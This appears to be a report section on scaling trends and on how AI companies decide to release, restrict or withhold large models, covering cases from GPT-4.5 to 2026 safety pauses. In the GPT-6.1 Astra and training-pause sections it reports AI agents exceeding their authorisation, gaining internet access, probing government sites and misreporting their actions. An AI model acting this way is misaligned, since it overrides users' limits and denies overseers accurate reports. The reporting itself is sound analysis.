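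Counting large models has the same problem. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But developers often publish too little to estimate compute directly. To find models above a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores as high as those of models known to be that large. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but using compute estimates inferred from scores to test whether scores still rise with compute would be circular.

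Company spending is easier to estimate. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals are a poor guide to spending on any single run, because final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Forecasters who lengthened their timelines after GPT-5 may still be right about the final date, but any who expected progress to slow down soon were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, six months after GPT-5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, five times as long as GPT-5's.

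By November 2026, opinion had moved the other way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a large deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Nobody can score the new forecast before the end of 2027. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so it isn't a direct test of pretraining. If that estimate is right, AI could improve quickly even if larger pretraining runs brought only the modest gains that scaling laws predict.

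## How companies decide to release, limit or withhold a large model

The trend comparisons above mostly use models that companies chose to release, but a company doesn't have to release a model after finishing a large run. It can sell the model to everyone, charge a high price for it or offer it to only a few customers. It can keep the model in-house and distil it into smaller ones, as Meta did with Behemoth. If the model isn't good enough, the company can train it further, go back to an earlier checkpoint or give up on it. It can also change its decision later, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers after selling it to them for less than five months.

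### Why the training bill should not count

By the time a company decides what to do with a finished model, it has paid for the training and can't get the money back, so only future costs and benefits should affect the decision.

Suppose a company has spent $400 million training a large model and has 100,000 GPUs free for the next six months, or about 440 million GPU-hours. Each GPU-hour costs $2, and customers would pay $4 for the answers the large model produces in one. Releasing the model would earn about $880 million after running costs, more than twice what it cost to train. But the company also has a smaller model with a waiting list, and customers would pay $6 for each GPU-hour of its answers. Running the smaller model on the same GPUs would earn about $1.75 billion after running costs, so releasing the large one instead would leave the company almost $900 million worse off.

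Without the waiting list, the large model would be worth releasing even if it earned only $50 million more than it cost to run. The company would not recover the $400 million it had spent, but it would lose $50 million more by withholding the model.

Past spending helps a company estimate what a similar run might cost. It can also influence the release decision when it shouldn't, for example if the managers who approved the run want something to show for it.

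A company may limit access to a popular model because it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants it. In September 2026, so many people used GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

A company that waits for more chips or a better version may also find that its model is worth much less when it goes on sale, because competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold annual decline in the price of a given ability, which works out to a drop of about a quarter in six weeks. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and six weeks at that rate would cut them by almost 40%.

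Releasing a weak model can hurt a company's reputation. Kahn wrote that the launch of GPT-4.5 only highlighted how OpenAI was struggling to stay at the front. Caution can help a company's reputation, at least with potential employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined the company because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice once candidates told them this.

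The risk that a model will do serious harm is the hardest thing to price, partly because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose that waiting costs a company $500 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. Waiting is worthwhile for society because it prevents $1 billion of expected damage. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting saves it just $100 million on average, and a company that cared only about profit would release the model without waiting. OpenAI's leaders write in *People must remain in control of the future* that they look at AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. In this example, the commercial and human perspectives lead to different decisions.

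### Models that may cost too much to sell

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a research preview, which committed the company to less than an ordinary launch would have. Less than seven weeks later, in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (April 2025), it told developers that on July 14 it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, the service that lets them use OpenAI's models in their own products. The company said GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks, and much faster and cheaper.

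GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The request in the earlier example, which cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5, would cost 0.8 cents with GPT-4.1, about one twenty-eighth as much. At that price, GPT-4.1 only had to perform close enough to GPT-4.5 to satisfy most customers.

The withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4.5 was expensive than that it was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that developers liked the model's creativity, humour and writing, and promised to carry those qualities into later models. It also kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, where it could limit each subscriber's use.

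It is less clear what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release the model later that year, but it did not. In November, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the previous Opus, though by less than its size and cost would suggest. That month, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the company still planned to release a Claude 3.5 Opus.

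In December 2024, SemiAnalysis gave a much more favourable account, reporting that Anthropic had finished the model and that it had improved about as much as scaling predicted. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept the model in-house because using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money than releasing it. The large model supposedly wrote synthetic data for Sonnet and helped judge Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning.

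In January 2025, Amodei contradicted part of this account in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, denying that a larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His denial is explicit and he would know, so it should count for more than an anonymous report. But he also wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which fits the version released in June 2024. His denial may not cover the extra training behind the upgraded Sonnet that Anthropic released that October.

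Amodei also didn't say whether Anthropic had finished a Claude 3.5 Opus or how good it was. If Bloomberg was right, the model's absence is evidence that scaling disappointed, whereas SemiAnalysis's account implies that scaling worked and the model was more valuable for training other models than as a product. Anthropic released its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, but the release didn't settle which account was right.

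### Models that companies judged too dangerous

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because it considered the model's cyber abilities too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it offered partners up to $100 million in credits to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that early tests had put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos and that GPT-5.5's launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI checked the claim by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The benchmarks mostly measured how well a model could exploit known weaknesses. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

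It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding weaknesses. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But people were also spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools.

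The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim about one of the two skills it named. A shortage of chips may also have been a reason to limit access, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much it mattered. The public knows far more about Mythos Preview than about Claude 3.5 Opus because partners and outside testers could use Mythos Preview.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

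Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model didn't check back for further instructions when it should have.

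People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Nobody has suggested that it was too weak to sell. Some of the persistence that would have made it useful on long tasks may also have made it more likely to go beyond its instructions.

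OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, so holding back its successor cost less. Many customers who would have paid for 6.1 could still pay for 6, and OpenAI lost only the extra revenue 6.1 would have earned over 6. A company whose best model is already behind its competitors' would lose much more by waiting.

Press accounts differ on whether the decision was final. Ray and Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had shelved or cancelled the model, while Beaumont called it a delay. The difference may matter little in practice, since a company can correct the model's behaviour with more post-training and release it under another version number.

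### The training pauses of 2026

Companies also held back models that they hadn't finished training. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these pauses in 2026:

| Disclosed | Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | No end date announced |
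| September | Anthropic | Some AI training | Not disclosed, mostly over by September |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | About four weeks |
| November | Anthropic | The start of its next pretraining run | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run, which it had put on hold by August, was for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended. The hold therefore doesn't show that the company had lost faith in larger base models.

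OpenAI began slowing its work on Astra on August 7 because early tests suggested the model might have reached a "Critical" level of cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay. OpenAI's policy had already committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Because OpenAI made this commitment before it had the model, the policy is better evidence of a real safety reason than an explanation given afterwards.

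Safety work also made training more expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning cost $100 million, monitoring all of them would add about $20 million.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after it began slowing development. Later that month it paused training again, after agents acted beyond their instructions and a research model gained limited internet access. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it resumed reinforcement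 learning in October with tighter security and no internet access (see also Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused parts of its AI work after incidents of its own and had since resumed most of it.

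#### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

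Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks in late 2025. But Anthropic can use the same chips for experiments, post-training or customers while a pretraining run is delayed, so it probably loses less than six weeks of progress.

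For the same reason, outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is genuine. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably reveal it. That is reasonable, but it assumes that employees know the original schedule and are willing to speak.

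Some critics thought the delay was real but much too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

### When the government decides

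Governments can also take a model off the market. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

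A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

Neither case is evidence that the models were weak. Anyone tracking only the best model Anthropic had on sale would have seen capability drop in mid-June and recover in July, although nothing had changed technically. A 30-day review would also delay public access to models that companies already have.

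### What a missing model can tell outsiders

When an expected model doesn't appear, it may be too weak, too expensive to run or, in its developer's judgement, too dangerous. The first and last explanations have opposite implications for progress. Suppose that companies finish six large models, which improve on their predecessors by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points on some test, an average of 7. If the companies withhold the two weakest, the average among the released models rises to 9. If they instead withhold only the strongest, as too dangerous, the average falls to 6. If they withhold all three, it is 8.

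Outsiders who see only the released models can't correct for this without knowing why the others weren't released. The problem also affects the trends in the previous section, because when companies quietly drop large models that score poorly, the remaining models make scaling look more reliable than it is. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon show that very large runs can succeed, but we don't know how many similar runs companies abandoned. Holding models back for safety reasons has the opposite effect and has become more common in 2026, so the best public model may now be a worse guide to what the leading companies have.

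The following signs can help to tell the explanations apart:

| Sign | Too weak | Too expensive | Too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Nobody outside the company | Customers who pay a high price or accept tight limits | Selected partners, or staff under extra security |
| What the company publishes | New dates, or nothing | Prices and warnings about capacity | Safety results and the standard the model failed |
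| What comes next | More training, or a lower version number | A cheaper model with similar scores | The same model or a successor with stronger safeguards |
| What outsiders find | Scores close to the previous model's | Good scores but little use | High scores on the abilities that worried the company |

Test results from people outside the company are the best evidence, because they can separate a strong model from a weak one whatever its developer says. Prices are the next best, because a company that charges 28 times as much for one model as for another is probably being open about how expensive the first is to run. Silence is the least informative, because a company that keeps a good model private to train other models may say as little as one that has trained a bad model.

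Companies' own explanations need more care, because a company with a weak model has an obvious incentive to blame safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its pretraining delay, while Alphabet's fell on the news of Gemini 3.5 Pro's trouble with coding. These moves are only limited evidence of that incentive, since shares move for many reasons and Anthropic had been on the stock market for only eleven days.

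A safety explanation is easier to believe when it includes something embarrassing or damaging to the company. OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. A company that only wanted to hide poor coding scores could have given a less embarrassing reason, such as that the model needed more time.
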